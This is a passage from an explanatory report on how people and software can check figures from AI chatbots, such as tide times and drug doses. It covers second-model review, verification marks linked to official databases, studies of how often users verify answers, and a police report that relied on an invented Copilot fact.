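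The change was so small because, in the formula for joint error, lower correlation reduces only the overlap beyond what chance would produce, and chance overlap made up about half of the total. Individual pairs differed far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A user choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy on similar questions than to which company made it.

### Testing with opposite claims

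Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. They gave each model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

The test misses a shared error when either model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. A model may accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those answers are as consistent as correct ones. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those 10, the test detects six shared errors. It misses the other four because, in each, at least one model rejected the true claim and so answered consistently.

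In the researchers' experiments, the test exposed 71% to 98% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their yes-or-no answers. Much of that success came from the models' tendency to answer yes to almost anything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78% on three of the four sets of claims. The more consistently a model answers, the fewer errors the test can find.

A walker could use the same method by asking in separate sessions whether low tide is before 9:00 and whether it is after 9:00. Two yeses would show that the model is unreliable on this question. But if the model has the time from the wrong port's table, it will answer no and then yes, and pass because the answers are consistent.

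### What a second model can catch

Models share only some of their errors, so a second one can still catch many of the rest. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 figures wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will be wrong on about 37 figures. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on the HELM leaderboard, the results are:

| | First model right | First model wrong | Total |
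|---|---|---|---|
| The two models disagree | 63 | 78 | 141 |
| The two models agree | 837 | 22 | 859 |

Comparing the models flags 78 of the first model's 100 errors. Of the figures they agree on, 2.6% are wrong, compared with 10% before. The true result could be better, because a number can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It could also be worse if both models read the same faulty web page or receive the same wrong body weight.

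Tan and colleagues found much less overlap than Kim and colleagues. They took the questions on which one model, Qwen2.5-14B, had given the same wrong answer on every attempt. A second model, Llama3.1-70B, also made the same error every time on only 9.6% of these questions. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models had got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included those that the second model got right. The questions Tan and colleagues used also had open-ended answers, like most questions about a dose or a tide.

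A second model can also catch errors that the first makes with no sign of uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to another. On general-knowledge questions, this score ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The study used small models and needed access to their internal probabilities, which ordinary chatbots don't display. A chatbot user can instead have the second model produce its own answer, which worked better than the score in the study but took more computing. Asking directly whether the first answer was correct worked much worse.

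The closest test to checking a written plan is an experiment from October 2026 by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Song compared pairs of reviews, each done in a fresh session:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 (42.7%) |
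| Claude Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 (56.7%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude alone found 21 of the errors, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and both found 35. Neither found the other 65.

The advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the gap. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better as a reviewer than Claude itself. The experiment has other weaknesses:

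- Song worked alone and made this comparison after collecting the data, and the pair of reviews in the table was among the best of those available.
- A program decided whether a review had found an error, using line numbers and Korean keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Two thirds of the Claude reviews in this comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of their findings.
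- The original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists.
- All the material was in Korean and about software or technical subjects, which may say little about doses or tides.

Song's results also give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. In single reviews by Claude or GPT-5.4, roughly seven in ten findings matched none of the planted errors, although some may have been genuine faults. Reviewing models from other companies sometimes reported that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data. A second model with older information could similarly object to a correct new dose limit.

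Reviewers were better at finding false statements than omissions. Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions of necessary information, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. That is a poor result for safety planning, where the missing item may be the height of the tide or the maximum number of days to take a medicine.

### When to ask a second model

A second model is most useful for deciding which figures to check first. If a plan has 20 figures and two models disagree on three, the user can start with those three. A second model also helps with figures that have no source of record, such as the walking time between two villages, although measuring the route on a map gives better evidence than either model's reply.

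To keep the check independent, a parent could open a different chatbot, enter the child's weight from the scales and the strength from the bottle, and ask for the dose without mentioning 4.5 mL. Asking which page each model used also helps, because two answers based on the same page count as only one source.

If the replies differ, asking a third model is a poor way to settle it, since two of the three may share an error. The disagreement is a reason to check the tide table or the label. Even if the replies agree, the user should still check the official source for any figure that could cause harm if wrong, because a model can at best reproduce the official figure, and its reply doesn't guarantee that it has. The official document can also be wrong or out of date, but it has a publisher, a date and an edition, so the user can find out which figure currently applies.

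Once someone has looked up the time of low tide at Sully Island in the official table, asking a second chatbot for it adds nothing. It would be more useful to ask what else the crossing depends on. The reply might mention the height of the tide or the weather, which the walker could then look up, but Song's results suggest that it could easily leave out something important.

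## Can software verify figures automatically?

Software can compare the numbers in a reply with official data before the user sees the reply. This way, nobody has to remember to check, but the software needs official data it can read and a fixed rule for what counts as agreement.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method for chatbots with access to a database. The method controls which numbers appear on the screen with a mark of verification, but it does not make the AI model more accurate. The World Bank, where Solatorio works, uses it in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for development statistics.

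Suppose a user asks how fast the economy of the Philippines grew in 2024:

1. The AI model requests the figure from the database.
2. The database returns a claim, which is a record containing the value, what it measures, the country, the year and an identifier. In Solatorio's demonstration the value is 5.69201612823412% and the identifier is 0328.
3. The model writes its reply and puts a tag with that identifier around the number.
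4. A separate program finds the claim with that identifier and compares its value with the number in the reply, using a rule chosen beforehand.
5. The app adds a check mark if the two agree and a warning sign if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark, and the reader should treat it as unverified.

The model in the demonstration rounded the figure to 5.69%. The rule required an exact match, so the app displayed a warning. A looser rule prevents this false alarm by rounding both numbers before comparing them. The table applies Solatorio's rules to four possible replies.

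| Number in the reply | Exact match | Two decimal places | One decimal place | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Warning | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 5.7% | Warning | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 6% | Warning | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4% | Warning | Warning | Warning | Verified |

Because the rule rounds the model's number too, the whole-number version accepts anything from 5.5% to just under 6.5%. Solatorio's introduction gives 6% as an example of a damaging error for this statistic, yet a loose enough rule would accept it. Another rule allows a tolerance, but only if the reply contains a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 5%, "about 5.5%" would pass but a plain "5.5%" would not. For drug doses, Solatorio suggests that data providers may require an exact match.

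The app makes the comparison when it displays the figure because the model's text can't be trusted to report the result. A model can type a check mark like any other character, and it may change a number even when told to copy it exactly. The app ignores check marks in the model's text and adds its own only after the comparison, so an invented number can get a mark only if it happens to satisfy the rule for a real claim. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a citation doesn't offer this protection.

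Solatorio proves that no number gets a check mark without a matching claim, but correct numbers also go unmarked if the model leaves out their tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models added tags reasonably often, but gives no rate. The method also doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates, so in the syrup example it could mark the label's 20 mg per kilogram but not the child's dose of 4.5 mL.

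### Checking whole reports and decisions

A report contains many statements that no database lists. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert write damage assessments of medical devices. It uses a small AI model and runs checks before and after the model writes.

The first check applies logical rules to the expert's notes. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the notes don't meet this rule, the model doesn't start writing.

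The second check compares the draft with the notes. For dates, numbers and identifiers, a program looks for an exact match after allowing for format, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. Full statements can be worded in many ways, so the program calculates their similarity to the notes using five measures, such as shared keywords. The comparison runs in both directions, because content found only in the draft may be an invention and content found only in the notes may be an omission.

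Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each part of the system 100 times on genuine statements from past reports, statements with planted errors, and versions with important information removed.

| What the software checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
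| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

Exact matching still missed 17% of the false values, presumably because the program first has to recognise a value in the text, and its patterns don't cover every way of writing one. The system could score perfectly on required information because people had already listed what a report needs. A tide planner could use the same kind of rule to withhold an answer until it has the port, the date, and the time and height of low water. The detection rates don't show how many correct statements the system flagged. A draft that repeats a wrong serial number from the notes would pass.

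Even if every figure is correct, the decision based on them may be wrong. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested a way of scoring decisions, which they call GLEAN. An AI agent reads a patient's history, requests examinations and names a disease. GLEAN retrieves a clinical guideline for that disease and has an AI model judge whether each step of the agent's work fits it. The score for a step, s, is the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". With one guideline, GLEAN combines the scores for T steps as follows:

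S = sum over steps i of 0.5^(T − i) × ln(sᵢ ÷ (1 − sᵢ))

A score above 0.5 raises the total, a score below 0.5 lowers it, and each step counts twice as much as the one before. Scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 give a total of about 2.1. If the second step had matched the guideline as well as the first, the total would be about 3.2. GLEAN then converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct, using a formula fitted to 100 cases with known answers. If the result is uncertain, GLEAN adds another guideline and tests whether the steps match a competing disease just as well.

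The test of GLEAN used hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis. Two Qwen models each supplied 2,000 attempted diagnoses, half of them wrong. For the larger model, the full version of GLEAN ranked a correct diagnosis above a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the half it rated most likely to be correct, 11% were wrong. Much of GLEAN's accuracy depended on the guidelines. With the smaller model, a simpler version ranked diagnoses correctly 86% of the time when given the full text of a guideline and 63% when given an empty page instead.

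GLEAN used the same AI model to make the diagnoses and judge the steps, which makes its checks less independent. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated its usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but this rating measures their opinion of the tool, not whether it improved their decisions. Zhang and colleagues also caution that guidelines can be flawed or out of date.

### AI models connected to official databases

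Connecting an AI model directly to an official database can prevent many recall errors. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund system in which the model only turns the user's question into a database query. The official agency's database supplies the number, so the user gets exactly the published figure.

Connecting an AI model to a data source can make its figures much more accurate. In a pilot by the U.S. Digital Corps, a government technology programme, ChatGPT and Gemini without a connection correctly answered 0% of questions about federal spending and 2.1% of those about local health data. According to FedScoop, accuracy rose to 95% on both datasets when models were connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. The government's announcement, *USDC Fellows publish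 report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026), says accuracy improved "by 95%", but 95% was the level reached. The tests included Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

Newer models have done worse on harder questions. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using the database of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each question named the right dataset, and the model attempted it three times under four conditions.

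| What the model received | Programs that ran | Answers exactly right | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| A description of the dataset and its codes | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The description and up to three tries, with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The description and up to three tries, without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

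The description helped mainly by specifying which codes to use. The model selected the wrong category of data in 39 of 90 attempts without the description, but in only four with it. Error messages added no measurable benefit beyond that of retrying, probably because they reported programs that failed to run, not those that ran but fetched the wrong data.

Of the 21 failures in the table that remained with the description and error messages, only four had the wrong values. Nine had the wrong structure, six the wrong unit and two the wrong category. In an earlier version of the test, Necula did not tell the model exactly how to format its answers. The score with error messages was then 53.3% instead of 76.7%, mostly because the scoring program rejected correct rankings because of a label.

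Software can also fail to find the right table. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, tested four models on 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands. They scored each query from 0 to 1 by how closely its measures and categories matched the expected ones. On the English questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.87 when the researchers supplied the right tables and 0.62 when a search tool had to find them. Part of the drop came from the search tool, whose top five results included every necessary table for only 65% of the questions. But on 45 of 307 questions, all four models selected wrong categories even with the right tables, so comparing their answers could have missed a shared error.

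Few final answers matched the expected output completely (at most 16% in any test with the right tables), but this understates the models' accuracy. For example, when asked how much electricity one sector in the town of Amstelveen received in 2010, GPT-6 Sol returned the right number but failed because it left out columns that repeated the town, year and sector.

All of these tests used statistical data, so their error rates don't apply to tides or medicines. A query for low water at a named port on a named day has fewer parts to get wrong than most of Eurostat's queries. A query for a drug dose may have more, since the answer depends on the patient.

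### What a verified mark leaves unchecked

A check mark from Proof-Carrying Numbers shows that the model faithfully reproduced a number from the database, but the model may have requested the wrong number. A chatbot connected to official tide tables could look up the wrong port, receive 9:30 and display it with a check mark to someone about to walk to Sully Island.

Choosing the right data is difficult because similar labels can have different meanings. Lageweg and colleagues note that "green energy" may include biomass fuel in one official table and exclude it in another. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) reports that, in pilots with government data in Brazil and Uruguay, the greater challenge was conveying what the data meant, and that an AI system without this context will often supply its own. An evaluation of AI answers about American education and workforce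 data, summarised by Giving Compass, found that models answered different questions from the ones asked. Pointing them to the right sources and tools did not improve the results, although it did in the Digital Corps pilot.

The words around a verified number can also be wrong. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in the Philippines "is projected to be 5.69%", although the record it received didn't describe the figure as a projection. If the rule had required a match to two decimal places instead of an exact match, the figure would still have received a check mark. The rule compares only values, so it would also accept the Philippine figure in a sentence about another country.

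Omissions get no warning, so a reply with a verified time for low water but no height would look complete. The World Bank's *Data analysis (Data360)* page tells users of its chatbot that the check marks are not "legal or audit sign-off" and do not replace their own judgement. Users can do some of the remaining checking by opening the record behind a check mark and comparing it with their question.

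Automatic comparison could make that work easier by freeing people from checking digits. Solatorio did not test this and leaves the behaviour of users to future research. The closest evidence comes from a trial of HAIMEDA in which one expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. The expert may have used some of the time saved to examine the content more closely, or the AI model's drafts may have needed more correction. The trial did not count the errors caught in review, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

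## Do people carry out the checks they could make?

Links, citations and verification marks help only if people look at them. Most chatbot users say they check answers at least some of the time, but the evidence about their behaviour is less encouraging.

### What people do and what they say they do

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine chatbots questions and judged how accurate the answers were. The researchers gave no instructions about references but recorded how often the students hovered over one, which often opens a preview, or clicked on it. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the chatbots above 4 out of 5, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

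Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots or to estimate a rate for the public. The chatbots date from July 2025, and wrong answers to questions such as why leaves change colour had no consequences. Cursor data also doesn't show whether a student read a source's name on the screen. However, the students' task was to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer may check even less.

In a much larger study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, together with the message each user sent next. The conversations came from two public collections and ran until October 2025. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

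The 28.7% is not the share of answers that people verify, because it includes messages such as "Are you sure?", which only return the question to the same model. It also leaves out people who clicked on a source or looked elsewhere without saying so, because the records don't show this. The study excluded every answer that got no reply, so a walker who read a tide time and closed the app would not appear in it. An AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the doubts it detected, but nobody measured how many it missed.

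Users may also have had few links to follow. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. A small audit suggests that about a third of the detected appeals were false detections. After correcting for these, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses, though the collections may not preserve every link that users saw.

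People describe themselves as more careful than this. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of those who used AI models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% that they did so selectively and 11% that they never did. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted that they accepted AI summaries uncritically.

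Other surveys give very different numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Only 14 said they always verified answers, while 39 said they never did. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The samples and questions differed, but the gap between 38% and 1.4% is a reason to put little weight on people's claims that they always verify.

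The surveys are more useful for showing when people think a check is worthwhile. A quarter of the respondents to Ryser and colleagues said this depended on the consequences of a mistake. They tended to check material for work or a university essay and to skip simple facts and general knowledge. The time of low tide is a simple fact on which a life may depend, so it is hard to say whether they would check it. Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, which would not have helped at Sully Island, where 9:30 looked like any other tide time.

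### Displays of uncertainty and sources

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people check more when a chatbot shows how unsure it is. The participants were 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same screen. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays.

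| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

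The display that reduced checking split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The odds ratio, which is 1 if a display makes no difference, was 0.42 for clicking a link and 0.81 for searching. Highlighting individual words instead made people more likely to agree with the AI (odds ratio 1.62), although the red highlights were meant as a warning.

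The paper's click percentages may be average clicks per question rather than shares of questions, because one of their confidence intervals runs up to 103%, which is impossible for a share. The direction of the effect would be the same either way.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people judge the answer from the screen instead of going elsewhere. One participant did not verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". But the scores came from the AI model, so anyone who relied on them was using the model to check itself. No display significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers. Participants scored above the 50% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI, but they still accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Losing those checks apparently made little difference on questions this hard, but it could matter more for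 a tide time, which a single look at the official table can settle.

Warren and colleagues tested simpler labels on 5,151 Americans in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, and some had neither.

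The type of label made little difference. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, the significant gaps between types were only about 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations, and they disappeared afterwards. The label's content mattered slightly more than its type. Among people who saw a confidence label, "high" instead of "low" raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to correctness.

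People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others by about 0.16 standard deviations, whichever label they saw, which is little extra caution for a drug dose. The experiment asked for opinions of a screenshot and gave people nothing to check, so it doesn't show whether more sceptical people would have looked up the dose. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found one way a label might discourage checking. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

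Warnings in ordinary wording also seem to have little effect. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, people's odds of asking for evidence rather than accepting an answer were only about 1.10 times as high when the answer contained uncertain language as when it did not.

When people do look at the evidence, its form affects how well they judge an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI model's explanation. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from its averages. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2*w* − 1).

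| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

People who read the AI explanations missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy hides this because they accepted nearly every answer, and 70% of the answers were correct. The test was harsh because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answers. The harm was concentrated in lists and summaries. For short answers, such as a study's location, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy.

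Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the evidence, so their results measure how well people check but not how often. For a single figure, a quoted passage from the source appears to save time without making the check much worse. A second AI model's defence of the figure is a poor substitute for that passage.

### A football match that never took place

Institutions have more people who could catch an error, but those people still have to check. On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi fans in the stadium. A safety advisory group, a local forum on public safety at events, had advised excluding them, and it relied on West Midlands Police to assess the risk. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported the police inspectorate's preliminary findings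 to the Home Secretary.

On 16 October the group first advised against admitting the fans. After public criticism it prepared to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report with "robust" information. The report listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Someone from the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

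The error passed through several hands:

- **The person who searched.** The IOPC, the watchdog for police misconduct in England and Wales, is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.
- **The intelligence unit.** The force had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the report's contents never went through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.
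- **The senior officers.** The commander who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force. Nobody at that level caught the error.
- **The advisory group.** Its members could have questioned the evidence, but Cooke concludes that the force argued its case so emphatically that they had little choice. The force had also sent an unusually large number of senior officers to the meetings.

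Looking up either club's results for November 2023 would have exposed the error at any of these stages. The force bypassed the intelligence unit's check. Senior officers did give their approval, but there is no sign that they compared the claims with their sources first. Approval without that comparison resembles a nurse's primed check.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report but does not attribute them to Copilot. One was the claim that 5,000 Dutch police officers had been deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Nobody could confirm what the commanders had originally said, because the force had not recorded the meeting and an officer had thrown away the handwritten notes.

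Most of these inaccuracies made the Maccabi fans appear more dangerous. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, influenced the force's assessment. It is less clear how much the invented match influenced the ban. The group had not heard about the match when it gave its first advice on 16 October, although Cooke believes the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds.

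The force then struggled to establish where the claim had come from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 6 January 2026 that the force had not used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that Guildford blamed a Google search, then apologised by letter on 14 January and named Copilot. If the force had noted the source beside the claim, it would have had the answer in October. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that MPs later found Copilot had contributed more of the inaccurate evidence. The radio station LBC reports that the force has since blocked all access to Copilot. The block removes one source of errors but would not have corrected the figure of 5,000 officers.

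### Why people don't check

Effort partly explains why people don't check. The students in the nine-chatbot study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, and people interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they might skip the sources when in a hurry. But the 1,000 Americans in the survey were, on average, neutral on whether checking takes too long (2.92 on a five-point scale). Effort is also a weak explanation for the police report, since looking up a fixture takes a minute and the force had a unit for validating information.

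The evidence on trust is mixed. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57), but accepting the answers may have led them to trust it. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the display that reduced checking did not significantly raise confidence in the AI in the main analysis. Participants rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.41 out of 5 and in their own final answers at 4.21, even though they had agreed with the AI about two thirds of the time. People can apparently distrust a chatbot in general and still feel sure of an answer they took from it.

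Plausibility is the best-supported explanation for why people skip checks. Warren and colleagues found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents check only what looks wrong, so a believable error rarely prompts a check. The error about a match against West Ham was believable because it included a real opponent and competition and an exact date. The students who were satisfied with answers without opening the references fit the same pattern. However, none of these studies varied plausibility while holding everything else constant.

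Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person relies on someone else to check, could explain why so many people handled the police report without catching the error. The IOPC announced in August 2026 that it was investigating people at several levels, including Guildford, who has since left the force, for possibly failing to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. It has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Confirmation bias and the bypassed intelligence unit could explain the failure equally well. Better evidence for diffusion comes from the early-career nurses described earlier, who caught more errors when no colleague would check after them.

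Some people also don't check because they don't know how. For those who do know how, the main problem is deciding to check. Someone who checks only the figures that look wrong will miss most believable errors, so it is safer to choose which figures to check before seeing the answers, based on the harm a mistake would cause. In an organisation, one named person should open the source for each of those figures and record what it contains. Whoever approves the document should ask to see that record.

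## What can a user without expertise check, and what can they not?

Someone who opens the official source for every important figure can still miss an error, because some checks require knowledge of the subject. A non-expert here means anyone without training in the subject of the plan, so a pharmacist planning a mountain walk may be one.

| Kind of error | Can a non-expert find it? | What the check takes |
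|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Usually | Another look at the scales, the bottle or the map |
| Wrong reference value | If the official source states the value plainly | Finding the right document and reading the right row |
| Wrong formula | Seldom | Knowing which formula suits the case |
| Wrong arithmetic or unit | Yes | A calculator and the unit of each number |
| Poor applicability | Only if the mismatch involves something familiar | Knowing which features of the case change the answer |
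| Omission | Seldom | A list of what the plan needs, from somewhere other than the reply |

A user without expertise can catch copying, arithmetic and unit errors with only care and school mathematics. For example, a parent can see that a reply used 15 kg when the scales show 18 kg, or that it treated pounds as kilograms.

A wrong formula is harder to find because repeating the calculation repeats the error. Naismith's rule, a common way to estimate walking times, allows an hour for every 5 km plus an hour for every 600 metres of climbing. For a 10 km route with 800 metres of ascent, it gives 3 hours 20 minutes. If a chatbot ignores the climb and divides 10 km by 5 km an hour, it will answer two hours, and a beginner who checks the division will get the same result. The beginner may suspect that two hours is too short, but needs the rule to calculate the missing 80 minutes.

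### Reading the official table

Even looking up a reference value can be difficult. In a Bangor University survey of 1,368 people in the UK and Ireland, only 24% could read and interpret a tide table correctly, and only half checked tide times before going to a beach. The university's *Warning to beach goers about the threat of tidal cut off*, which gives the initial findings, reports that 38% of the British public didn't know that the tide usually comes in twice a day. Someone who doesn't know this could see one high tide pass and think the beach was safe until the next day.

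The 24% figure probably understates how many people can find a time in a tide table. Elisabeth Morris-Webb, one of the lead researchers, says the difficulty is in applying the table to a local walk, which takes more than reading it. The table doesn't show that the sea can fill creeks behind a walker on a sandy beach, or close off a small bay at a headland. Of the 15% of respondents whom the tide had cut off or nearly cut off, almost 60% said its speed had surprised them.

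AI models may also have trouble with tide tables. Grice's *Planning a festive swim?* reports that when the BBC asked ChatGPT the question whose answer had misled the two people at Sully Island, it gave the same wrong time, and on another attempt it was five hours out. Steven Schockaert, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, suspects that the model struggled to pick the right value out of a table.

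### Two rescues after a correct figure

Bro Radio reports that the two women in the other Sully Island rescue had checked the tide times and followed the RNLI's safety advice. High tide was not due until 8 pm, but when they started back just before 5 pm, the sea already covered the causeway. An RNLI team told them to stay where they were, and a lifeboat brought them back.

They had kept close to a published rule. The RNLI has described the causeway as open from three hours before low water to three hours after, based on tide times for Barry. Low water comes roughly 6 hours 12 minutes before high water, so it was at about 1:48 pm that afternoon, and the RNLI's window ended at about 4:48. The British Mountaineering Council gives a shorter window of two to two and a half hours, which would have ended between 3:48 and 4:18.

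Nothing suggests that the tide times were wrong, but the women had not checked the height of the tide, which also affects how soon the causeway floods. No AI model was involved, but a chatbot that correctly gave high tide as 8 pm would have left them in the same position. Tide tables usually print the height beside the time, so they may have had the figure they needed.

On 3 October 2025, two young walkers climbed Cader Idris, an 893-metre mountain in Wales, during Storm Amy. They were new to mountain walking and had used AI to check the weather and choose their equipment. They reached the summit, realised they were in trouble and took refuge in a shelter. Rescuers reached them at 10 pm, according to *Young walkers stranded on peak in storm* (Hughes, 2025). The Met Office had a weather warning in force for Wales, and winds in the region exceeded 80 mph.

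Phil Britton, who leads the local rescue team, told Grice that the pair had everything on a normal kit list. Britton thinks they also had a report of 60 mph winds on the summit, but "to them it didn't mean anything". A 60 mph wind is force 10 on the Beaufort scale, which is a storm.

The women on Sully Island didn't know which figure to look up, whereas the walkers apparently had the wind forecast but didn't know what it meant for them. Comparing it with another forecast would have shown, at most, that the winds might be even stronger. They needed someone to tell them that beginners shouldn't be on a summit in such winds.

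### What medical advice leaves out

Omissions are also the main danger in medical advice from AI models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026) tested 20 general AI models and four AI tools for clinicians. The 100 basic cases came from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by the harm that taking or omitting them could cause. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

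The table shows the share of cases in which following the advice could have caused severe harm. The figures are from the study, as reproduced in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026).

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (for clinicians) | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (for clinicians) | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
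| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
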